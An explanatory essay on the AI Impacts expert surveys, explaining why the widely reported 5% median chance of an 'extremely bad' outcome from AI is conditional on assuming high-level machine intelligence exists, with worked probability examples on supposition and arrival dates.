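# What AI researchers' extinction probabilities mean when human-level AI is assumed

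## What were the researchers asked, and what did they answer?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group asks published AI researchers how soon machines will reach various abilities and what that will mean for humanity. The survey's best-known result is 5%, the median probability that researchers gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example, in each of the three rounds with published results.

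Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts had told the researchers to assume that a very capable kind of AI will exist one day, and asked how good or bad the results would be. The 5% is therefore conditional on that assumption, and how far it differs from a plain forecast depends on wording that the headlines left out.

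### Who takes the survey

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, has led every round of the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 post on the survey's methods, she explains that the questions have stayed almost entirely the same between rounds, apart from additions and small updates, so that answers from different years can be compared.

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had recently published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of the roughly 4,271 people contacted, 738 responded. For 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and wrote to everyone whose email address it could find, around 20,000 people. This time 2,778 responded, about 15% of those it reached. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 or an equivalent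 reward for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes.

People who publish in machine learning are not necessarily good at prediction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". They still think such people are among the best placed to make an educated guess, because these experts know the technology and have watched it develop.

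As of early December 2026, AI Impacts does not appear to have released the results of its 2024 round. It announced in October 2025 that they were "coming soon", and the same notice was still up in June 2026. The newest figures in the series therefore date from October 2023.

### High-level machine intelligence

The 5% figure assumes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to leave aside tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI would therefore exist once machines could do all the work, even if most employers still paid people to do it.

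This definition is much stricter than "human-level AI", the phrase journalists and researchers often use for it. An AI system that only equalled a competent professional in every field would not qualify, because HLMI has to do better. Machines that outdid people at all desk work but could not wire a new house would not qualify either, because "every task" includes manual ones. A robot surgeon that operated better than any human but at ten times the price would not meet the cost requirement.

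AI Impacts asked some respondents for dates in terms of HLMI and others in terms of occupations. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

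Grace and colleagues call the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates surprising and do not know the reason for it. If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter. But the questions also differed in other ways. Respondents who dated FAOL had to date the automation of several particular jobs first, and only those who dated HLMI had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The question that produced the 5% figure does not involve FAOL, but the gap is still a reason to read that question closely, because experts from the same population gave such different answers to two descriptions of nearly the same thing.

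### What a conditional probability is

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Suppose a family planning a Saturday picnic thinks there is an 80% chance they will cancel if it rains, and a 5% chance if it stays dry, because somebody might fall ill. The 80% is conditional on rain, so the family could stand by it even if they thought rain was very unlikely.

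To get the overall chance of cancelling they need a weather forecast as well. If the chance of rain is 10%, then rain contributes 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, and dry weather contributes 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The total is 12.5%. This is an unconditional probability, because it assumes nothing about the weather. With B for the outcome and H for the assumption, the conditional probability is written P(B | H), and the family's sum has the general form

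P(B) = P(B | H) × P(H) + P(B | not H) × P(not H).

In the ESPAI question, H is the statement that HLMI will exist at some point, and B is an extremely bad long-run impact on humanity. The 5% is an estimate of P(B | H), the probability of B given H. A researcher who thinks HLMI is a few years away and another who doubts it will ever be built can both answer 5%, because both are asked to assume that it will exist.

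### The impact question

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) prints the question in full. It begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then judged how good or bad the overall impact of HLMI on humanity would be in the long run, by dividing 100% among five kinds of impact. In the 2023 survey, respondents could not continue until they had done this. The table gives the five options as respondents saw them, with the average answers.

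| Kind of impact | Mean, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" | 27% | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| "On balance good" | 30% | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| "More or less neutral" | 20% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| "On balance bad" | 14% | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 9% | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

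The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size, so at least half of the respondents gave the last option 5% or more and at least half gave it 5% or less. The mean is the average, and a minority of very high answers can pull it well above the median. AI Impacts calculates the median for each option separately, which is why the medians for a given year do not add up to 100%.

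Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Across the whole sample, 64% put some probability on both extremes.

Respondents' answers varied widely around the median of 5%. In 2022, a quarter of them gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while 48% gave it a chance of 10% or more.

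### The extinction questions

"Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" is a loose description, and AI Impacts wanted to know what people had in mind when they put a number on it. In 2022 it therefore added two questions that name the catastrophe directly, and in 2023 it added one more. All three ask for the probability of the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline:

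- The any-cause question concerns "future AI advances" bringing this outcome about, at any time and in any way.
- The loss-of-control question concerns "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" bringing it about, again at any time.
- The 100-year question, new in 2023, repeats the any-cause wording and adds "within the next 100 years".

For example, if a terrorist group used an obedient AI system to design a virus that killed everyone, the deaths would count under the any-cause question but not clearly under the loss-of-control question, since the system did what its users wanted.

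None of the three questions mentions HLMI, so the answers are unconditional probabilities. Respondents had to allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds HLMI, and could also count disasters caused by AI that falls well short of it.

A consistent person also can't give extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general, because loss of control is one way those advances could cause extinction. Nor can they give extinction within 100 years a higher probability than extinction at any time. AI Impacts uses the second point to argue that if the median researcher puts the risk within a century at 5%, the median for all time is presumably at least 5%.

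### Who got which question

Most ESPAI questions go to a random fraction of respondents, which lets AI Impacts cover many topics in a short questionnaire and compare different wordings. But in 2023 the impact question went to everyone, and 2,704 people (97% of respondents) answered it. Each person also received one of the three extinction questions, chosen at random, at the end of the survey. About half got the any-cause question, and about a quarter got each of the others. In total, 2,637 people (95% of respondents) answered an extinction question.

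Of the 2,778 people who took the survey, 655 answered the 100-year question. AI Impacts had given the rest a different version, but this design has led to the misunderstanding that they declined to answer. Because the assignment was random, those 655 are a fair sample of everyone who took the survey.

In the 2022 survey, only some respondents were asked an extinction question. The two versions received 149 and 162 answers, compared with 559 for the impact question. The 2016 survey had no extinction questions. The impact question is therefore the only one of the four with answers going back to 2016, and the only one with many answers in both 2022 and 2023.

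No one answered two extinction questions in the same round, so comparing the any-cause and loss-of-control results means comparing two different groups of people. But nearly everyone in the 2023 data answered both the impact question and one extinction question.

### The answers

The next table compares answers to the impact question with answers to the extinction questions. The 2023 medians and means come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares and numbers of answers come from Grace and colleagues. The impact question's figures are for the "extremely bad" option.

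| Question | Round | Assumes HLMI? | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question | 2022 | Yes | 5% | 14% | 48% | 559 |
| Impact question | 2023 | Yes | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |
| Any-cause question | 2023 | No | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control question | 2023 | No | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| 100-year question | 2023 | No | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |

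In 2016 the median on the impact question was also 5%, and the mean was 9%. In both 2022 and 2023, the median was 5% on the any-cause question and 10% on the loss-of-control question.

The median answer to the impact question held steady between 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, back to its 2016 level, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell by ten percentage points. AI Impacts had expanded its sample from two venues to six, which may explain part of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues, NeurIPS or ICML, held very similar opinions to the full sample.

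The 10% median for loss of control looks inconsistent, because researchers seem to have given the narrower event twice the probability of the broader one. AI Impacts, discussing the same pattern in 2022, offered two possible explanations. The difference could be noise, because different people answered the two questions. Or it could come from the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge a specific, vivid story more likely than a general one because it better matches what they imagine.

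In 2023, a small difference in answers made one median twice the other. On the loss-of-control question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median was 10%. On the any-cause question, 47% did, so the median was below 10%, at 5%. A four-point difference between samples of this size could plausibly be chance, although its appearance in both rounds counts somewhat against that. Either way, the two groups' opinions were much closer than the medians suggest.

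A larger oddity is that the mean answer was 9% on the impact question, which assumes HLMI, but between 14% and 19% on the extinction questions, which don't. Assuming the most powerful kind of AI should not make the risk look smaller, especially since "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction does. The difference may be partly due to format, since the impact question asked people to divide 100% among five options, while the extinction questions asked for a single number.

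The article's abstract combines these different quantities in a single range, reporting that, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% is from the impact question and is conditional on HLMI existing, while the 51% is from the loss-of-control question and is unconditional.

The 5% figure can cause the same confusion, because it was the 2023 median on the impact question, the any-cause question and the 100-year question. Someone who writes that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction from AI could be quoting any of the three. If the figure comes from the any-cause question, the sentence is close to accurate, provided that "extinction" includes permanent disempowerment. If it comes from the impact question, the writer has left out the assumption that HLMI will exist and has treated human extinction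 as the only outcome respondents were rating, when the question gave it only as an example.

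## What does assuming that HLMI will exist settle, and what does it leave open?

The headlines omit the assumption that HLMI "will at some point exist". A researcher who sees little danger in AI because he or she thinks machines will never be that capable had to judge the risk without relying on that reason.

"Every task" includes AI research, chip design and military planning, so respondents also had to picture machines that beat people at all three. The assumption also implies that civilization lasts long enough, and has enough computing power and energy, for somebody to build such machines. But machines that beat people by a small margin at a slightly lower price would still qualify as HLMI.

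### What counts as existing

The most natural reading is that HLMI exists once somebody has built it. Grace and colleagues paraphrase the assumption this way in a figure caption, writing that HLMI "will be built at some point". But AI Impacts also told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, which allows a weaker reading. In the survey's questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, a task counts as feasible if a leading lab could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not the lab chooses to. By that standard, HLMI would exist if labs knew how to build it but a treaty stopped them.

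Respondents who counted futures in which HLMI is never built had a reason to give lower probabilities, since HLMI could hardly cause extinction in those futures. Counting only futures in which HLMI exists fits the question better, because AI Impacts asked about HLMI's impact on humanity, and HLMI would have little impact if nobody built it.

### Futures that the assumption rules out

HLMI might never exist for several quite different reasons:

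- Machines might always remain worse or more expensive than people at some tasks.
- Governments might ban HLMI and enforce the ban for good.
- A nuclear war, a natural pandemic or an asteroid might wipe out humanity first.
- AI well short of HLMI might cause a catastrophe that ends technological progress.

Respondents had to ignore all of these futures. Leaving out the asteroid doesn't affect an estimate of the risk from AI, but leaving out catastrophes caused by weaker AI does. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a virus that killed everyone before anyone built HLMI, AI would have contributed to human extinction, but the impact question excludes this future.

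Many AI researchers take dangers of this kind seriously. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues report that 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. A scenario like this does not require machines that can do every task. The answers don't show how likely respondents thought it was, because people can worry about an event for its severity as well as its probability.

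Assuming that HLMI will exist "at some point" does not rule out a disaster that humanity recovers from, because the phrase sets no deadline. The assumption would still hold if survivors rebuilt civilization and created HLMI in the year 2500.

Even in futures with HLMI, the question leaves out some harm from AI. The AI Impacts questionnaire asks about the overall impact "of this", meaning of HLMI existing. Suppose a dictator used AI weaker than HLMI to take permanent control of the world, and the regime built HLMI a century later. The dictatorship would be a terrible result of AI, but not an impact of HLMI.

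### What the assumption leaves open

Very different futures can satisfy the assumption that HLMI will exist. In one, a company racing its rivals builds HLMI in 2030, has no reliable way to control it, and releases it for anyone to use. In another, an international project builds HLMI in 2150 after decades of safety research, and governments allow it to run only at a few guarded sites. Most people would give these two futures very different chances of ending in disaster.

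The assumption leaves open when HLMI arrives, how fast technology advances afterwards, who builds it, which safety methods the builders have, and what regulations they face. It also leaves open how widely people use HLMI, so respondents had to guess at adoption even though the definition included an instruction to ignore it. A single answer has to average over all these possibilities, with more weight on those the respondent thinks more likely.

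Two researchers can therefore both answer 5% while expecting very different futures. One may expect careful builders to face a very hard technical problem, while the other expects careless builders to face a fairly easy one. Two researchers who agree about how dangerous each kind of future would be may also give different answers, because one of them thinks the dangerous kind is more likely than the other does.

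### Turning the 5% into an unconditional figure

The formula from the picnic example can turn the survey's conditional probability into an overall forecast, provided that B covers any extremely bad outcome caused by AI, including AI weaker than HLMI:

P(B) = P(B | H) × P(H) + P(B | not H) × P(not H).

Let H be the event that HLMI exists and B the event that AI causes a disaster. Then P(B) = P(B | H)P(H) + P(B | not H)P(not H). By the definition of conditional probability, P(B | H) = P(B and H) / P(H), so the first term is the probability of a future with both HLMI and an AI-caused disaster. The second term is the probability of a future with such a disaster but without HLMI.

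A researcher might think there is an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 5% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The 5% comes from the survey, and the other numbers are for illustration. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 800 contain HLMI, and 40 of those (5%) end in an AI-caused disaster. Of the 200 futures without HLMI, 2 (1%) end that way. The total is 42 in 1,000, so the researcher's unconditional probability is 4.2%.

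The survey's 5% is slightly too narrow for this sum because it leaves out harm that weaker AI causes before HLMI arrives. The sum also works only if all its probabilities come from the same person. Combining the survey median with someone else's estimate of P(H) may give a number that matches no one's opinion.

The next table keeps the 5% and the 1% fixed and changes only the probability that HLMI will exist.

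| P(H) | Risk from futures with HLMI | Risk from futures without HLMI | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.95% | 1.2% |

The conditional and unconditional figures are almost the same for someone who is nearly sure that HLMI will come. But if someone gives it a 5% chance, the overall risk is only 1.2%, and about four-fifths of that comes from weaker AI, so you could learn little from their answer to the impact question about how much danger they expect.

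The unconditional figure can also be higher than the conditional one. Suppose a researcher is confident that scientists will develop HLMI unless a disaster stops them, and so puts P(H) at 95%. Most futures without HLMI then involve a disaster, and the researcher might think that weaker AI causes the disaster in 40% of futures without HLMI. The unconditional figure is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%, or 6.75%, compared with the conditional 5%.

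In 2023, the mean answer was 9% on the impact question, which assumes HLMI will exist, and 16.2% on the any-cause question, which doesn't. Futures without HLMI probably explain only a small part of this gap. If a person with these average views put the probability of HLMI at 80%, futures with HLMI would contribute 0.8 × 9%, or 7.2 percentage points, to the 16.2%. The other 9 points would have to come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so AI would have to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in 45% of those. Few people who expect AI to stay below HLMI would put the risk that high.

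### Why the survey does not supply P(H)

AI Impacts asks when HLMI will exist, not whether it ever will. In one version of the question, respondents give the chance that HLMI exists within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the other, they give the number of years until that chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In both, AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, so even the probabilities for distant dates don't account for some ways HLMI might fail to appear.

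Someone who sees an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist can't name a year by which that chance reaches 90%. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" in such cases. For the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years, and they report that the exact number did not affect their analysis. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's answers. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so the combined forecast treats HLMI as certain to arrive eventually. This makes sense for estimating dates, but it means the forecast can't be used as evidence for P(H).

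### Two ways to assume something

People can assume the same thing in two different ways, and the choice can change the probability they give to something else. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) illustrates this with the assassination of President Kennedy in Dallas. If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else must have, since somebody certainly did. But if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, Kennedy would probably have left Dallas unharmed.

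Philosophers call "suppose he didn't" an indicative supposition. A person treats the assumption as news and revises their other beliefs to fit it, including beliefs about how it came to be true. "Suppose he hadn't" is a subjunctive supposition. Here the person treats the assumption as a change imposed on the world and leaves everything that happened beforehand as it was. Eva and colleagues describe this as imagining that a "local miracle" made the assumption true. The two kinds can be called the news reading and the intervention reading.

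*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates the difference with a numerical example. Alice works in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.5%. The alarm goes off in 98% of cases with a fire and 15% of cases without one. Her overall chance of hearing the alarm is therefore 0.005 × 0.98 + 0.995 × 0.15, or about 15.4%.

If Alice treats the assumption that the alarm has gone off as news, it is evidence of a fire, and the chance of a fire rises from 0.5% to 0.0049 / 0.154, or 3.2%. If she instead imagines that a malfunction set off the alarm, the chance of a fire stays at 0.5%, because setting off an alarm doesn't start fires. The chance that people evacuate is 98% either way, since evacuation depends only on the alarm. The choice of reading therefore changes the probability of the alarm's causes but not of its effects.

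The choice of reading can matter even though the impact question is about the effects of HLMI. Those effects depend partly on the circumstances in which HLMI arrives, and its arrival is evidence about those circumstances.

### When the two readings give different numbers

Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, compares several formulas for subjunctive supposition. One of them is easy to apply here. It divides the possibilities into background conditions, written K, and works out the risk under each. For the intervention reading, with the probability written P(B // H), each condition keeps the weight it has today:

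P(B // H) = sum over all K of P(K) × P(B | H and K).

For the news reading, the weights change to reflect the news that HLMI came:

P(B | H) = sum over all K of P(K | H) × P(B | H and K).

Suppose a researcher considers only two background conditions, one in which science carries on undisturbed and one in which a major war badly disrupts it. HLMI is more likely if science carries on. It is also safer in that case, because people who build HLMI in the aftermath of a war have had less time for safety research and have less reason to trust one another.

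| | Science undisturbed | Science disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Probability today | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that HLMI comes | 90% | 40% |
| Probability given that HLMI came | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI comes | 3% | 23% |

The third row follows from the first two. The chance that science continues undisturbed and HLMI arrives is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the chance that science is disrupted and HLMI still arrives is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. HLMI therefore has an 80% chance of arriving overall, and science is undisturbed in 90% of the cases where it does.

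On the news reading, the risk is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23%, which is 5%. On the intervention reading, it is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 23%, which is 7%. The researcher has the same beliefs in both calculations, but the news reading gives a lower figure because the arrival of HLMI is evidence that the war didn't happen.

The gap can be much larger if people would build HLMI only when they judged it safe. *Indicative versus subjunctive in future conditionals* (Morton, 2004) describes a similar case. Observers watch Lara walk up to a bomb that is probably live. Live bombs carry orange paint, which Lara can see and the observers can't. The observers can say "If Lara touches it, it will explode", because the bomb is probably live. They can also say "If Lara touches it, it will not explode", because she would touch it only if it were a dud. Both statements are reasonable, although they sound contradictory.

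The bomb example applies to HLMI if its builders can tell in advance whether it will be safe. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 50% risk of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose also that careful builders would go ahead in 90% of the harmless cases and 10% of the dangerous ones. If HLMI is built, the chance that it is dangerous is then only 10%, so the risk on the news reading is 0.1 × 50%, or 5%. On the intervention reading, the chance that it is dangerous stays at 50%, so the risk is 0.5 × 50%, or 25%.

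The difference can also go the other way. If HLMI is more likely to come when companies are racing and ignoring safety rules, its arrival is evidence that circumstances are dangerous. Suppose a race and a period of restraint are equally likely today, and HLMI has a 90% chance of coming in a race and a 30% chance under restraint. Given that HLMI came, the chance that there was a race is 75%. If the risk is 6% in a race and 2% under restraint, the news reading gives 5% and the intervention reading gives 4%.

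### Which reading to use

The formula for the unconditional figure is only correct on the news reading, because P(B | H) in that formula is the share of futures with HLMI that turn out extremely badly. In the example of the careful builders, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, so on the news reading it contributes 0.5 × 5%, or 2.5 percentage points, to the overall risk. Using the 25% from the intervention reading instead would give 12.5 points, five times the correct figure.

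Deciding whether to build HLMI is a different problem. Schwarz notes that people use indicative supposition to test hypotheses and subjunctive supposition to plan and make decisions. A government considering a crash program to build HLMI would want to know what HLMI would do in the world as it is. Deciding to build HLMI can't make it safer, even if its existence would normally be a sign that it was safe. Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it would bring about, so they use subjunctive supposition for this decision. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by what it would be evidence of, so they use indicative supposition even for decisions, as Eva and colleagues explain.

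### Which reading the question invites

The wording of the impact question does not settle which reading respondents should use. "Assume that HLMI will at some point exist" sounds indicative, but Schwarz points out on his blog that English usually marks the difference only in the past tense. Morton concludes from cases like Lara's that wording alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to classify statements about the future. Dudman, in *Thinking about the Future*, argues, against most of his colleagues, that "If Oswald does not shoot Kennedy someone else will" belongs with the subjunctive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) treats ordinary statements about the future as indicative, but calls the classification controversial and notes that Jonathan Bennett changed his mind about it.

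The rest of the impact question gives some support to both readings. The word "impact" suggests the intervention reading, because it directs attention to what HLMI would cause. But an intervention has to happen at a particular time for there to be a history to hold fixed, and "at some point" doesn't specify a time. Laws and safety methods would be very different if HLMI appeared by miracle in 2030 than if it appeared in 2130. The news reading doesn't need a date, because a person can consider all the futures in which HLMI comes. That makes it the better default, although respondents may not have followed it.

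The ambiguity matters less the more likely a respondent thinks HLMI is, because learning something they already expected changes their other beliefs very little. In the calculation above, the two answers can't differ by more than the probability that HLMI won't come. They are therefore within one percentage point of each other for a researcher who is 99% sure of HLMI, but could be far apart for one who gives it a 20% chance.

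The difficulty is greatest for people who are certain that HLMI is impossible. For them P(H) is zero, so calculating P(B | H) would require dividing by zero, and the news reading gives no answer. The intervention reading can still give one, just as people can discuss what would have happened if Oswald had missed. In 2023 these respondents had to give numbers anyway, because the impact question was the survey's only mandatory question.

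## How do the unstated arrival date and takeoff speed enter the answer?

The impact question doesn't specify HLMI's arrival date or takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI and technology advance once HLMI exists. A researcher who thinks either one affects the danger has to average over the possibilities, so researchers with very different views can give similar answers.

### Averaging over dates

The formula for the news reading works for dates if the background conditions are bands of years, written D:

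P(B | H) = sum over all D of P(D | H) × P(B | H arrives in D).

The bands must not overlap and must cover every possible HLMI arrival date, so that the weights P(D | H) add up to 100%.

Suppose a researcher called Anna gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving before 2040, a 40% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2070, and a 30% chance of arriving later. She thinks early arrival is dangerous because safety researchers would have had little time, so she puts the risk at 12% in the first period, 3% in the second and 0.67% in the third. Her answer to the impact question is 0.3 × 12% + 0.4 × 3% + 0.3 × 0.67%, which is 3.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 percentage points, or 5%.

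Ben has the same expectations about dates, but he thinks the danger depends on what the machines can do, regardless of how long people have had to prepare. He puts the risk at 5% in every period, so his answer is also 5%.

Clara thinks HLMI is more dangerous if it arrives late. She argues that early HLMI would need so many scarce chips that a few governments could monitor it, but that cheap computing would later put it within anyone's reach. Her probabilities of extinction rise from 2% to 5% to 8% as arrival gets later, and they also average 5%.

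Now suppose AI progresses faster than all three expected, and each raises the chance of arrival before 2040 to 70%, leaving 20% for the middle period and 10% for the last.

| | Risk if before 2040 | Risk if 2040 to 2070 | Risk if after 2070 | Answer with weights 30/40/30 | Answer with weights 70/20/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12% | 3% | 0.67% | 5% | 9.1% |
| Ben | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
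| Clara | 2% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 3.2% |

Three people who gave the same answer to the survey now disagree by almost a factor of three, even though they heard the same news and drew the same conclusion about dates.

They would also disagree about slowing AI down. Anna has the most reason to favor a delay, although her figures don't prove that it would help. If she thinks early arrival is dangerous because it leaves less time for research, a delay would reduce the risk. But if she thinks early arrival is mainly a sign that companies are racing, a ten-year delay might change little if they race afterwards.

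The weights in the formula differ somewhat from the arrival probabilities that researchers give elsewhere in the survey, because the impact question assumes that HLMI will exist at some point. Someone who gives a 24% chance of HLMI before 2040, and an 80% chance that it will ever exist, should give the early period a weight of 0.24 / 0.80, or 30%. The timing questions also include the disruption clause, which the impact question lacks.

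### The forecast moved and the median did not

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the respondents' combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. If most respondents reasoned like Anna, their answers to the impact question should have risen.

| Round | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median, "extremely bad" | Mean, "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
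| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 5% | 9% |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 5% | 9% |

The median stayed at 5% throughout, while the mean did the opposite of what we would expect from Anna's reasoning. It rose between 2016 and 2022, when the 50% arrival date barely changed, and fell between 2022 and 2023, when that date became much earlier.

The jump in dates was probably real. Among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date had moved about 12 years closer (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 17 years). The wider range of conferences in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the old and new venues expected HLMI only about three months apart.

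But a 13-year shift should change the risk less than one might think. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about a 33% chance of HLMI before 2047. The 2023 forecast put that chance at 50%, a much smaller rise than Anna's move from 30% to 70%.

A researcher might believe that HLMI is four times as dangerous if it arrives before 2047 as it is afterwards, say 10% against 2.5%. With the 2022 weights, their answer would be one-third of 10% plus two-thirds of 2.5%, or 5%. With the 2023 weights, it would be 6.25%. Even if all the danger lay in arrival before 2047, the answer would rise only from 5% to 7.5%. Many people would round 6.25% to 5%, so a steady median is weak evidence that researchers see no link between date and risk.

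The fall in the mean is harder to reconcile with Anna's view. Under the same fourfold assumption, earlier dates alone should have raised the mean from 14% to about 17.5%, but it fell to 9%. For her view to hold, respondents would have had to cut the risk they assigned to each date by about half in little more than a year.

Researchers may have had reasons to change their opinions between the two surveys. In that time, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters warned about AI risk, and governments started working on regulation. A researcher could have concluded that people were finally taking the problem seriously, but the same events alarmed plenty of people. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions, which may have affected the answers even if opinions stayed the same.

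Researchers also disagree about whether faster progress is bad. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Some of those who chose a faster rate may have been thinking of new medicines and still have believed that speed adds to the risk of extinction. But if many researchers think an earlier arrival of human-level AI raises the risk and many others think it lowers it, earlier dates could leave the median answer unchanged.

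### Comparing people within one round

Comparing people who took the same survey would be more informative, because their dates differ far more than the combined forecast moved between rounds. Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the individual answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Among respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, but 15% answered 4% or lower and another 15% answered 75% or higher.

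Differences of that size should be easy to see in the risk answers. Suppose two researchers are sure HLMI will come, and both put the risk at 10% if it comes within 20 years and 2.5% if it comes later. If one gives a 4% chance of arrival within 20 years and the other gives 75%, their answers to the impact question should be 2.8% and 8.1%.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of respondents' arrival dates with their risk answers. Grace and colleagues checked only whether each varies with respondents' demographic details, and Adamczewski examined how to turn the survey's timing answers into a forecast. AI Impacts has released the anonymized responses needed for the comparison. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave usable dates for HLMI, and nearly everyone answered the impact question.

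A correlation between early arrival dates and high extinction probabilities would not explain why they go together. People who read a lot about AI risk may pick up both from the same authors, without deriving one from the other. The survey's design can help with part of this problem, because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of its timing question, and the version had a large effect on their answers. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date was 34 years away for respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years and 17 years away for those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

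The formats were assigned at random, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. If people base their risk estimates on the dates they have just given, the group with the earlier dates should answer the impact question differently. If the two groups' answers match, either the dates had little influence on the risk estimates, or the format changed the dates people wrote down but not what they believed.

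So far, the evidence comes from comparing different surveys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes from HLMI, while 38% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 gave 10% or more. This fits Anna's view that early arrival is dangerous. But Epoch AI describes the forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals with opinions common in the AI safety community, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to join that community. The comparison therefore can't show how much of their worry comes from expecting HLMI early.

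### Respondents educated in Asia

In the ESPAI data, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave both earlier dates for HLMI and higher extinction estimates. Grace and colleagues found that in all three rounds this group expected HLMI sooner than respondents who took their first degree in North America. In 2023 the group expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Its median on the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for respondents educated in North America or Europe.

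On the impact question, however, their median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as everyone else's. They were slightly more hopeful about other outcomes, with a median of 15% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% for people educated in North America, and 10% for one that was bad on balance, compared with 15%.

So this group gave higher probabilities only on the questions that do not assume HLMI. This may be because people who expect HLMI soon also tend to be more confident that it will come at all, which can raise their answers to those questions even if they think HLMI is no more dangerous than others do.

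Because the 100-year question has a deadline, its answer also depends on when a researcher expects HLMI to arrive. Someone who expects it in the 2030s will count almost all of its danger within the century, while someone who expects it around 2120 will count very little.

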